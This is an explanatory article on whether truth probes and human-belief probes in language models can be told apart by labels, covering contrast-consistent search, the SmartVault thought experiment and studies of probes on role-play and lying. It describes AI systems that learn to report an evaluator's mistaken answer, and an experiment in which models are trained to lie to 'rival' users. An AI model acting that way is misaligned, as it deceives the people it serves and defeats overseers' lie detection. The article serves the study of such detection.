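# Can people check the questions on which a truth probe and a human-belief probe disagree?

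## Truth probes, human-belief probes and the need for a label

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can write something false even when it contains the information to get it right. For example, it may repeat a popular misconception because people often write it. Some researchers therefore examine the model's internal state instead of relying on its output. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a model while it processes a statement and returns a score for whether the statement is true. A human-belief probe uses the same numbers to score whether some person or group would think the statement is true.

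People are right about most simple things, so a truth probe and a human-belief probe give the same scores on most simple questions. A researcher who has just trained a probe may therefore not know which kind it is.

### Reading truth from activations

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of usually a few thousand numbers, called activations. To build a probe, a researcher collects statements with known answers, runs each one through the model, saves the activations at one layer and one token, and fits a classifier to them. The classifier is often linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon,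 Africa and Black (2026) built a probe from 800 true and 800 false statements, using the activations at the last token of each.

The choice of layer strongly affects what a probe detects. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones, whether or not they contain a "not", becomes dominant only in the middle layers.

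Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On simple statements of the kind it was trained on, the probe of Sturgeon and colleagues reached 0.92 in a 70-billion-parameter model, even when the statements were in a chat format absent from its training. Results are weaker on harder material. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on trivia questions to catch errors in the answers of three small models, then tested them on two other question sets, where they scored between 0.57 and 0.74. The probes therefore pick up some signal on new questions, but not enough to serve as reliable lie detectors.

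A further problem is that when people label a probe's training data, the same labels stand for both what is true and what the labellers believe, so a classifier that fits one also fits the other. This makes a method that needs no labels look attractive.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

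The researcher takes a list of yes-no questions and writes out each one twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, which gives two sets of activations. These differ in two respects, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one of them is true and the other false. Only the second difference is of interest. To remove the first, the researcher subtracts from every "Yes" text the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns what remains into a probability:

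$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}(x)$ stands for the activations after the subtraction, $\theta$ for the weights, $b$ for a constant, and $\sigma$ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write $p^+$ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and $p^-$ for the probability that the "No" text is true. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

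$$L = \left(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. By itself it has a lazy solution, in which the probe gives 0.5 to everything. The second term, for confidence, rules this out, because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Some other cases show what the two terms do:

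| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

For the final answer the probe averages its two estimates of "Yes", here 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, and gets 0.85.

The last row of the table is the first row reversed, and it has the same loss. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups without determining which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues tried both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one, so even this label-free method used one bit of outside information. They also describe a way to do without the answers in principle.

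Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested misleading prompts, which put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. These prompts reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model stayed about the same.

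### Why human belief passes the same test

No term in the loss refers to truth. A person with a firm opinion on whether cats are mammals would accept one of the answers "Yes" and "No" and reject the other. Whether or not the opinion is correct, a probe that tracked it would give probabilities near 1 and 0, and its loss would be near zero, as it would be for a probe that tracked the facts. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, remark that one would expect this sort of consistency of every binary variable, "not just truth".

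Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and define a probe by $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The consistency term is then $(h - h)^2 = 0$. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. Every such rule therefore reaches the best possible loss, including "the person in the prompt thinks so" and a coin toss for each question. The theorem establishes only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe on a real model's activations can express them or that training would find them.

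Farquhar and colleagues tested this experimentally. In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter model processed film reviews, and the task was to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They introduced Alice in each prompt as an expert whom everybody copies, then added at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". CCS and two other unsupervised methods produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the review's sentiment poorly. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion with more emphasis. In a subtler version, on a different task, the prompt described Alice's general attitude without giving her opinion of the specific case. Almost half of the CCS runs still produced probes that predicted Alice's opinion, though the runs differed only in their random starting weights.

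CCS picks up Alice's opinion instead of the review's, probably because hers is more prominent. Schouten and Bloem analysed the terms of the CCS loss separately and found that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This term contributes much more to accuracy than the consistency term. On one set of film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 60% with the consistency term alone, but only to 81% with the confidence term alone. CCS finds something that varies strongly between the two texts of a pair. Often that is truth, because the researcher built the pairs to differ in truth, but CCS can pick up a prominent opinion in the prompt instead.

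The difficulty remains in later work. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, list human beliefs and political leaning among the features that may be more prominent than truth. They tested a range of methods on statements from a fact-checking website. Even when prompted to judge factual correctness, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning. They also point out that such a failure can go unnoticed, because people most want these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with.

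A truth-like feature is a signal in the activations that behaves as consistently as truth would, so that a yes to a statement goes with a no to its negation. The truth candidate is the truth-like feature, if there is one, that tracks what the model itself takes to be true. ("Takes to be true" refers to the information about the world that the model has encoded, and implies nothing about a mind.) A human-belief candidate is a truth-like feature that tracks what some person or group would believe. A model can contain both kinds of signal at once. Farquhar and colleagues found the reviews' real sentiment in the activations as a weaker grouping inside the groups for Alice's opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction for what people of past eras believed that is almost exactly perpendicular to the direction for truth.

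### The SmartVault

An earlier thought experiment has the same structure and shows more clearly why this is worrying. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a high-security building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building's machinery while people watch the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, computes what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches for sequences whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these keep the diamond safe, but others end with a fake in its place or a camera that no longer shows the room, and their videos look just as good.

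The predictor must somehow have represented the tampering to predict the video correctly in a case of tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on easy scenes, where they can tell what happened, and hope it also answers correctly on hard ones.

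This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator answers by translating the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone. If the video shows the diamond being stolen, both would answer that it is gone. If the diamond is stolen but the camera has been convincingly doctored, the direct translator would still answer that it is gone, while the human simulator would answer that it is there.

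If the people who label the easy scenes never make a mistake, both reporters fit the labels perfectly, so the training data favour neither. If they do make mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. A correct label on a scene that would fool an observer would favour the direct translator, but that label would have to come from some other source of knowledge. Christiano and colleagues make the same point, though they doubt that such labels are enough in the worst case.

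The truth candidate is the feature in a model's activations that corresponds to the direct translator, and the human-belief candidate is the one that corresponds to the human simulator. People have to train the two reporters, and may train them badly, but the model already computes the two candidates. There is therefore some hope of finding both candidates and comparing them.

### Listing the candidates, then choosing

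Collin Burns proposed to do just that. The plan starts from a guess that a model consistently represents only a handful of truth-like features. Training favours quantities that help to predict text, and both "is this true?" and "would people think this is true?" help with a great deal of text. "Would Bill Gates think this is true?" hardly ever does, unless the prompt brings Gates up. (Other researchers suspect that the list is enormously longer.)

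Burns also had to argue that the truth candidate would be on the list. Burns suspected that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a person would say and nothing beyond it, so the argument concerns later models that surpass people. If such a model is a good enough predictor and is given a series of questions too hard for anyone, each with its correct answer, it should continue with more correct answers. Representing that the text so far has been true helps it do this.

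If the list of candidate features is short, researchers can find them by running a method like CCS repeatedly, requiring each new feature to be uncorrelated with those already found, until no more features with a low loss turn up. They then have to identify which candidate represents truth. Burns expected this to take between one and three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits would be little to add after everything else.

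Burns hoped to get those bits without human judgement, by checking which candidate stays confident on questions that no person can answer. A more obvious way is to use a label. A question is a disagreement if two candidates give opposite answers to it. Disagreements are easy to find by running both probes over many questions and keeping those where one score is above 0.5 and the other below. A labeller, a person or procedure, then supplies the trusted answer, which rules out the candidate that gave the other one.

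With two candidates, one correct label on one disagreement is enough to choose between them. With more, each yes-or-no label splits the remaining candidates into those that gave the right answer and those that did not. A label can be guaranteed to eliminate at most half of them, so $N$ candidates need at least $\log_2 N$ labels, which is two for four candidates, three for eight and ten for 1,024. The number may be much higher, because ten labels are enough for 1,024 candidates only if somebody can find questions that split the remaining candidates evenly every time. A question on which one candidate disagrees with the other 1,023 will most likely eliminate only that one, and its label provides about a hundredth of a bit of information if all candidates are equally likely at the start.

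A label doesn't help us choose between the two candidate probes on a question where they agree. Both classify "cats are mammals" as true, so confirming it doesn't show which probe tracks the model's own view and which tracks its picture of human beliefs. Ten thousand similar labels wouldn't show this either. Labels on easy questions can still settle which end of a probe's scale means "true", which CCS leaves open. If both probes get an answer wrong, that may also show that the model is ignorant of the matter.

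Using one label to choose between two candidates also assumes that the label is correct and that the truth candidate is right on the question the labeller answers. If the labeller is right nine times in ten and the candidates were equally likely at first, one label leaves odds of nine to one, so a careful researcher would want several. The truth candidate can also be wrong, because it tracks what the model represents as true, and models make mistakes. If people are right and the model is wrong on the labelled question, a correct label eliminates the truth candidate.

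These are ordinary difficulties, and more labels would ease them. The source of the labels is a more serious problem. In the SmartVault, the two reporters disagree on the scenes that have fooled the people watching, and those people would normally provide the labels. With two candidates, Burns's plan depends on whether anyone can give a trustworthy answer to just one question on which they disagree.

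## The argument that no disagreement can be checked

Whether a question can be answered depends on who tries and with what. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but they could not confirm it by sight until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A question is therefore checkable only relative to a labeller, meaning that a stated person or procedure can answer it correctly with stated time, tools and information.

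The no-overlap claim is that no disagreement between the truth candidate and the human-belief candidate is checkable. The claim is easiest to defend when the labellers are the very people whose beliefs the human-belief candidate tracks. For that case there is an argument with four premises:

1. The human-belief candidate tracks the beliefs of the people who supply the labels, given the same information that they have when they label.
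2. It predicts their verdicts without error.
3. These people label a question correctly or leave it unlabelled.
4. The truth candidate is right wherever they are.

It follows that the two candidates agree on every labelled question. Suppose the labellers watch a video from the SmartVault and label the diamond as gone. They never label wrongly, so it is gone. The human-belief candidate predicts their verdict without error, so its answer is also "gone". The truth candidate is right wherever they are, so it gives the same answer again. In symbols, let $\ell(q)$ be the label on a question $q$, $y(q)$ the correct answer, $h(q)$ the answer of the human-belief candidate and $t(q)$ that of the truth candidate. Then for every labelled question

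$$h(q) = \ell(q) = y(q) = t(q)$$

Here $h(q) = \ell(q)$ follows from premises 1 and 2, $\ell(q) = y(q)$ from premise 3, and $y(q) = t(q)$ from premise 4. The candidates may still disagree on thousands of questions, but none of those questions gets a label.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes an earlier version of the argument about a system that people train to answer questions, like the SmartVault's reporter. That training gives premises 1 and 2 some support, because it rewards the system for matching these particular labellers as closely as possible. Training on ordinary text doesn't reward that match. If a language model has a signal for human belief, it learned the signal by predicting what very many people wrote, and nobody has fitted the signal to the few people who later label a researcher's questions. For probes,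 then, premises 1 and 2 are guesses about what a model contains.

### A thousand questions

A made-up example shows how bad the researcher's position can be. A truth probe and a human-belief probe each answer 1,000 yes-no questions. The truth probe is right on all of them. The human labellers are right on 700, confidently wrong on 100, and have no view on the other 200. The human-belief probe matches the labellers wherever they have a view. On the other 200 questions, it still gives a score above or below 0.5, and this forced guess is wrong half the time.

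| Questions | Labellers | Truth candidate | Human-belief candidate | Disagreements | Correct labels on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | right | right | right | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | confidently wrong | right | wrong | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | no view | right | right on 100, wrong on 100 | 100 | 0 |

The two candidates disagree on 200 questions, and the labellers answer none of them correctly. On 100 they give no answer. On the other 100 they confidently give the same wrong answer as the human-belief candidate, so those labels favour the wrong candidate. If the researcher scores both candidates on all 800 labels, the human-belief candidate matches 800 and the truth candidate matches 700. The researcher would then choose the human-belief candidate, which is wrong on one question in five.

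Seven in eight of the labels are correct overall, but the labellers' mistakes are related to which candidate is wrong, so a label on a disagreement does not give odds of seven to one for the candidate it supports. If the researcher sends only the 200 disagreements for labelling, 100 labels come back and all of them are wrong. Selecting the disagreements also selects the labellers' mistakes, so more labels from the same people would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong candidate.

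If the labellers had realised they couldn't answer those 100 questions and left them blank, premise 3 would hold, but both candidates would match all 700 labels and so would tie. Making people guess on the 200 hard questions doesn't help either. If they guess at random, their labels on the 100 disagreements among these questions split about evenly between the candidates. If the human-belief candidate can predict their guesses, all 100 of those labels match it.

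### What happens when a premise fails

The argument is valid, so the only ways around it are to deny a premise or to do without labels on disagreements. Denying a premise isn't enough by itself, because a premise can fail in ways that make things worse. The following table shows, for a single question, what can happen when one premise fails.

| What fails | Label | Human-belief candidate | Truth candidate | The label favours |
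|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | right | right | right | neither |
| Premise 1: the candidate tracks other people, or the same people with less information | right | wrong | right | truth candidate |
| Premise 2: the candidate mispredicts the labellers | right | wrong | right | truth candidate |
| Premise 3: the labellers are wrong | wrong | wrong | right | human-belief candidate |
| Premise 4: the truth candidate misses something the labellers know | right | right | wrong | human-belief candidate |

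The researcher gets a useful label only if premise 1 or 2 fails. When the labellers make mistakes, labelled disagreements do exist, contrary to the argument's conclusion, but they are the harmful kind from the example. Premise 3 only keeps wrong labels out of the data. The no-overlap claim doesn't need it, because premises 1, 2 and 4 already make both candidates right on any question that the labellers can answer correctly.

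Premise 1 is the easiest to deny because it is so specific. A model's signal for human belief may concern some other group. A clear example is the direction that Sturgeon and colleagues found for the beliefs of past eras. People from those eras will never label anything, and a reader with a modern textbook can identify their mistakes. Similarly, if the human-belief candidate tracks what most people believe, an expert may be able to correct a mistake that most people make.

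The labeller can also be the same sort of person with more information, such as a proof or an outcome that became known later. For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the machinery and try to fool another who watches the video. The operator, who knows the plan, then supplies the label.

In the example of the 1,000 questions, one such label would be enough to choose between the candidates if the researcher trusted it above the others, but it would make almost no difference if it counted the same as the rest. The truth candidate would match more labels than the human-belief candidate, 751 against 749, only once better-informed people had corrected 51 of the 100 wrong labels.

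One could reply that the model may also have a signal for what the expert or the operator would believe. Premise 1 would then hold with the expert or operator as the labeller, and the same argument would apply.

Premise 2 requires the human-belief probe to predict people's beliefs perfectly. If it predicts that people will fall for a trick that they in fact see through, the two probes disagree on that question, and people's correct label favours the truth probe.

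Premise 4 is plausible for very capable models and false for weak ones. Friedl and colleagues support it by proving that a system's best guess is correct if its observations are enough to settle the answer and it is capable enough. Their example of a football referee, who has to rule on offside from the linesmen's reports, shows how each condition can fail. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a mistake that no amount of skill could have prevented. Another referee has perfect linesmen but misuses their reports because he wrongly suspects them of taking bribes. A language model can likewise lack a fact that the labellers can see, or have the fact and draw the wrong conclusion.

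Two other proposals accept the argument and try to do without labels on the disagreements. One is to fit a probe on easy questions and hope that it still tracks truth on hard ones. The other, from Burns, is to check which candidate stays confident when nobody knows the answer.

### Two theorems about training on an evaluator's judgement

Friedl and colleagues state the worry about training mathematically. They use a causal influence diagram, a graph with nodes for events in the world, the AI system's decision and the reward it earns. An arrow between two nodes means that one influences the other, and an arrow from an event into the decision means that the system observes that event. In their simplest example, a system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine,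 so they can't directly reward correct answers about it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. An evaluator compares each answer with its own best guess, and the reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A system that always reports the evaluator's best guess is an evaluation simulator. This is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be human.

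One of the two theorems concerns an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $E$ the evaluator's answer and $o$ everything the system observes, including the question. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if some case in training satisfies

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o)$$

If the best prediction of the evaluator's answer differs from the best guess about what is true, then by the theorem every robustly capable system is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. A system is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward available in every variation of its environment.

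The proof rests on which answer earns more reward. Friedl and colleagues use the example of a system that judges whether code is correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. Suppose the engineer tends to overlook one kind of bug. If a program has that bug, the system might put the chance that the code is correct at 5% and the chance that the engineer passes it at 90%. Answering "correct" then earns the reward nine times in ten, and answering "incorrect" one time in ten. A system that maximises reward therefore answers "correct", even though it gives the code only a 5% chance of being correct.

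Random slips have a different effect because the system can't predict them. If the engineer spots every bug but presses the wrong button one time in ten, "incorrect" earns the reward 86% of the time, so the system gets more reward for honesty. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the system can learn the 100 confident errors, because the human-belief candidate predicts all of them. The discussion of the LessWrong post *A problem and three ideas* includes an informal version of this point.

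The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but makes some elsewhere. On the training cases, rewarding the true answer and rewarding the evaluator's answer favour the same behaviour. A system that aims to give the evaluator's answer everywhere therefore gets the maximum reward in training but repeats the evaluator's mistakes elsewhere. If the training method does not favour one robustly capable system over another, it may produce this system instead of an honest one.

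The argument depends mostly on the word "indifferent". A method is indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Once we assume that, it is not surprising that training *may* go wrong, which is all the theorem shows. A method that produced an honest system 999 times in 1,000 could still meet the definition. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no estimate of the risk.

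The theorem on learnable mistakes has a stronger conclusion, which covers every capable system, but it assumes more. It holds for almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, if the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects the reward only directly. It also applies only to systems that maximise the reward perfectly, which real training doesn't produce. Both theorems assume that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of them, and that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes.

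Both theorems also cover only training methods that depend solely on a system's behaviour. A probe reads activations, so the theorems don't directly apply to it, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on models' internals as a direction for further work. But this exception is narrower than it seems, because a researcher who chooses between two probes by how well they fit the labels is also using only answers. If both probes fit every label, this method gives no reason to prefer either, as with the training method in the theorem.

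Access to the activations helps only if the researcher uses a property of the probes other than their answers, such as how simple each probe is, the layer at which its signal appears, or how confident it is on hard questions. The researcher then needs a reason to think that this property is associated with truth. Christiano and colleagues considered training a reporter with several preferences of this kind, including preferences for simple reporters and for fast ones, and argued that each was insufficient in the worst case.

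A researcher with two probes has one advantage over a developer training a system, because the disagreements are easy to find and the researcher can look for help on exactly those questions. The theorem about perfect training doesn't cover the case where a better-informed labeller then answers one of them.

### An experiment with known answers

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the experimenter knows the answer to every question, including the disagreements. A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. To play the game well, the model must tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the model answers with a single letter, and which letter means 0 and which means 1 is set separately for each prompt.

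The answer that the game prescribes stands in for human belief. It always matches the true bit on ally trials and is always its opposite on rival trials, so ally trials resemble the questions that people get right, and every rival trial is a disagreement. Since the prescribed answer isn't what anybody believes, the experiment tests the logic of the argument, not whether models have a signal for human belief.

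Suppose a researcher fits a probe to the true bit using only ally trials. On these trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer give identical labels, so fitting a probe to either one produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the two sets of labels are opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to exactly 1.

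Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the model's final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. They ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, which means that they were excellent probes for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu then fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label. These scored 1.000 in all three runs. The pattern varied somewhat between models:

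| Model | Share of rival trials with a lie | AUROC, probe fitted on ally trials | AUROC, probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to lie to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to lie to rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives every rival the same value | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
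| Mistral-7B, gives every rival the same value | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows had the same kind of training but learned to give all rivals one fixed value, which is false about half the time. In these models, a probe fitted on ally trials tracked the true bit fairly well. The ally labels were equally ambiguous in every row, so their ambiguity can't explain which quantity a probe tracked.

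The results also depended on the layer. In the Gemma model trained to lie, probes fitted on ally trials ranked the rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers, but in one run the AUROC had dropped to 0.354 by layer 26 and was 0.008 at layer 27, out of 42 layers. A researcher who uses only questions on which the candidates agree may therefore get a good truth probe, but can't tell from the labels whether the probe is good.

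In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed a Llama model to lie to rivals, using 15 different wordings of the instructions. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, then fitted a new probe on ally trials for each of the other wordings. Under one of these wordings, the fixed probe and the new probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the rival trials the fixed probe scored 0.986 and the new one 0.080.

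More ally trials of this sort would not have separated the two probes, but a single pair of labelled rival trials, one for each value of the bit, probably would have. AUROC is the share of such pairs that a probe ranks correctly. It is 98.6% for the fixed probe and 8.0% for the new probe, so the fixed probe alone is right on at least 90.6% of pairs. This fits Burns's expectation that very little information would be enough.

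But keeping a probe fixed does not always solve the problem. Jayabahu applied probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, without changing them, to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit. In the Gemma model trained to lie, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 is flawed because the probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, while those fitted on ally trials alone had about 350. Additional ally trials would have been just as ambiguous, but Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the labelled disagreements.

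It is also unclear whether the successful probes detect something the model has concluded or just a stored copy of the prompt, which states the bit outright. The version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit addresses this. For instance, the prompt says that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, probes fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000 in deeper layers, which counts against simple copying.

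But the reversal was much weaker in this version. In a repeat run, the AUROC of probes fitted on ally trials fell no lower than 0.374 at the layers Jayabahu sampled. The model also played the game badly, lying on only 55% of rival trials and answering 73% of ally trials correctly. Three attempts failed to train a model to play this version well.

A perfect AUROC also does not show that the model uses the information. Jayabahu took the Gemma model that had been trained to lie and pushed its activations along the direction that the successful probe had found, but at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. The probe may have found a record of the bit that is accurate but has little influence on what the model says.

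Finally, Jayabahu had correct labels for the rival trials only because the experiment had set the bit. Jayabahu notes that someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no labelled examples of its lies.

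## Mistaken beliefs that a better-informed person can correct

By premise 1, the human-belief candidate tracks the people who supply the labels. But in a model that learned from the text of millions of writers, "what people believe" could mean several things:

- what a typical writer believes, popular errors included
- what one person in a given scene believes, such as a barista who had her back turned
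- what people of an earlier era believed
- what an expert with time and good sources would conclude.

A model could have a separate human-belief candidate for each of these. If experts do the labelling, premise 1 can hold only for the candidate that tracks what experts believe.

For the other candidates, a disagreement is checkable whenever the labeller knows something that the believer doesn't. Let $b_G(q)$ be the answer that the human-belief candidate for a group $G$ gives to a question $q$. As before, $t(q)$ is the truth candidate's answer and $y(q)$ the correct one. A correct label favours the truth candidate over this rival exactly when

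$$t(q) = y(q) \neq b_G(q)$$

This case requires questions that the group gets wrong and the model gets right. Such questions are easy to find, but a label on one of them is weaker evidence than one might hope.

### Popular misconceptions

In 2021 Lin and colleagues released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, most of them about common misconceptions in areas such as health, law, finance and politics. They wanted to test whether models repeat falsehoods learned from human text. *HalluLens* (2025) recounts that larger models tended to be less truthful in the original experiments. One would expect this if a model that predicts text better also reproduces its popular errors better. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the questions. *DISCO* (2025) used a revised set of 791, each with one best correct and one best incorrect answer. One question asks which company makes the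 objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans.

Anyone with a good reference book can label these questions, but they help choose between a truth probe and a probe for popular belief only when the typical writer holds the mistaken belief. A misconception can be on the list even if only some people believe it. If most people know that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, a probe for the typical writer's belief also gives the right answer, so the two probes agree. The answer key also contains some wrong or outdated answers, according to *HalluLens*.

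*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged, while the false ones are short and confident. A classifier trained to separate them reached an AUROC of 0.731 by detecting this difference in style. Another classifier, trained on people's judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.311, so it usually ranked the misconception above the truth. A probe could therefore score well or badly on TruthfulQA because it responds to how confident an answer sounds.

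*Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes an attempt to remove such cues by rewriting the answers, which requires care. If a false answer to "Do ostriches bury their heads in sand?" has to contain negations, it easily turns into a true denial of the myth. The rewriting instructions list several failures of this kind.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that truth probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, because models learn by imitating human text. The paper offers this as a caveat rather than a result. Separating accepted beliefs from facts requires a different kind of experiment.

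### Truth probes on a character's beliefs

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, among them a flat-earther, an astrologer and a medieval physician. Each character had about 100 yes-no questions on which the character's belief is false. They placed both the true answer and the character's answer after the same instruction to play the character, so that a probe couldn't tell the answers apart by the instruction alone.

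A second test separates belief from role-play. The prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, and adds that she may or may not voice it. In a third test, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. A probe that tracks truth should score near 1 on all three. These are the results for some of the probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

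| What the probe was trained on | Character's answers | Private belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.824 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Simple statements in chat format, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

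The probe in the first row is an ordinary truth probe, and it only weakly favoured correct answers over the ones the character believed. On private beliefs, the "Did you lie?" probe looks like an almost perfect truth probe. A researcher who labelled only those questions would correctly conclude that it doesn't track the character's belief, and might then trust it. But in the obedience test it mostly ranked obedient falsehoods above disobedient truths, so a label that rules out a human-belief probe may not rule out other probes that fail to track truth.

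Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row themselves. They trained it partly on questions where an instruction demands the wrong answer, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. Its perfect scores in the last two columns are not very surprising, because they chose the training data with these confusions in mind. The 0.976 is better evidence, since the training data contained no flat-earthers or physicians. They still expect further confusions that nobody has identified yet.

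### Superseded beliefs

People of the past, who can't be among the labellers, are a cleaner case. Sturgeon and colleagues used a language model to write statements for 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Darwin and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler. Each character has 120 statements of each kind. An era-believed statement is false today, but the character would have accepted it. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". An era-false statement is on a similar topic and is also false today, but the character would have rejected it. The truth probe gave these average scores, where higher means more likely to be true:

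| Kind of statement | True today | Accepted then | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | yes | yes | 0.41 |
| Era-believed | no | yes | −1.10 |
| Era-false | no | no | −0.97 |

If the probe had tracked the beliefs of the era, the first two rows would have had similar scores. Instead, superseded beliefs scored slightly lower than falsehoods that people of the era would also have rejected. The 15 characters have 1,800 era-believed statements in total, and each could be a checkable disagreement between the truth candidate and a candidate for what people of that era believed.

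Sturgeon and colleagues also tested statements that are true today but that people of the era rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s. When the model wasn't playing a character, the truth probe scored these slightly lower than era-true statements, but the difference could be due to chance.

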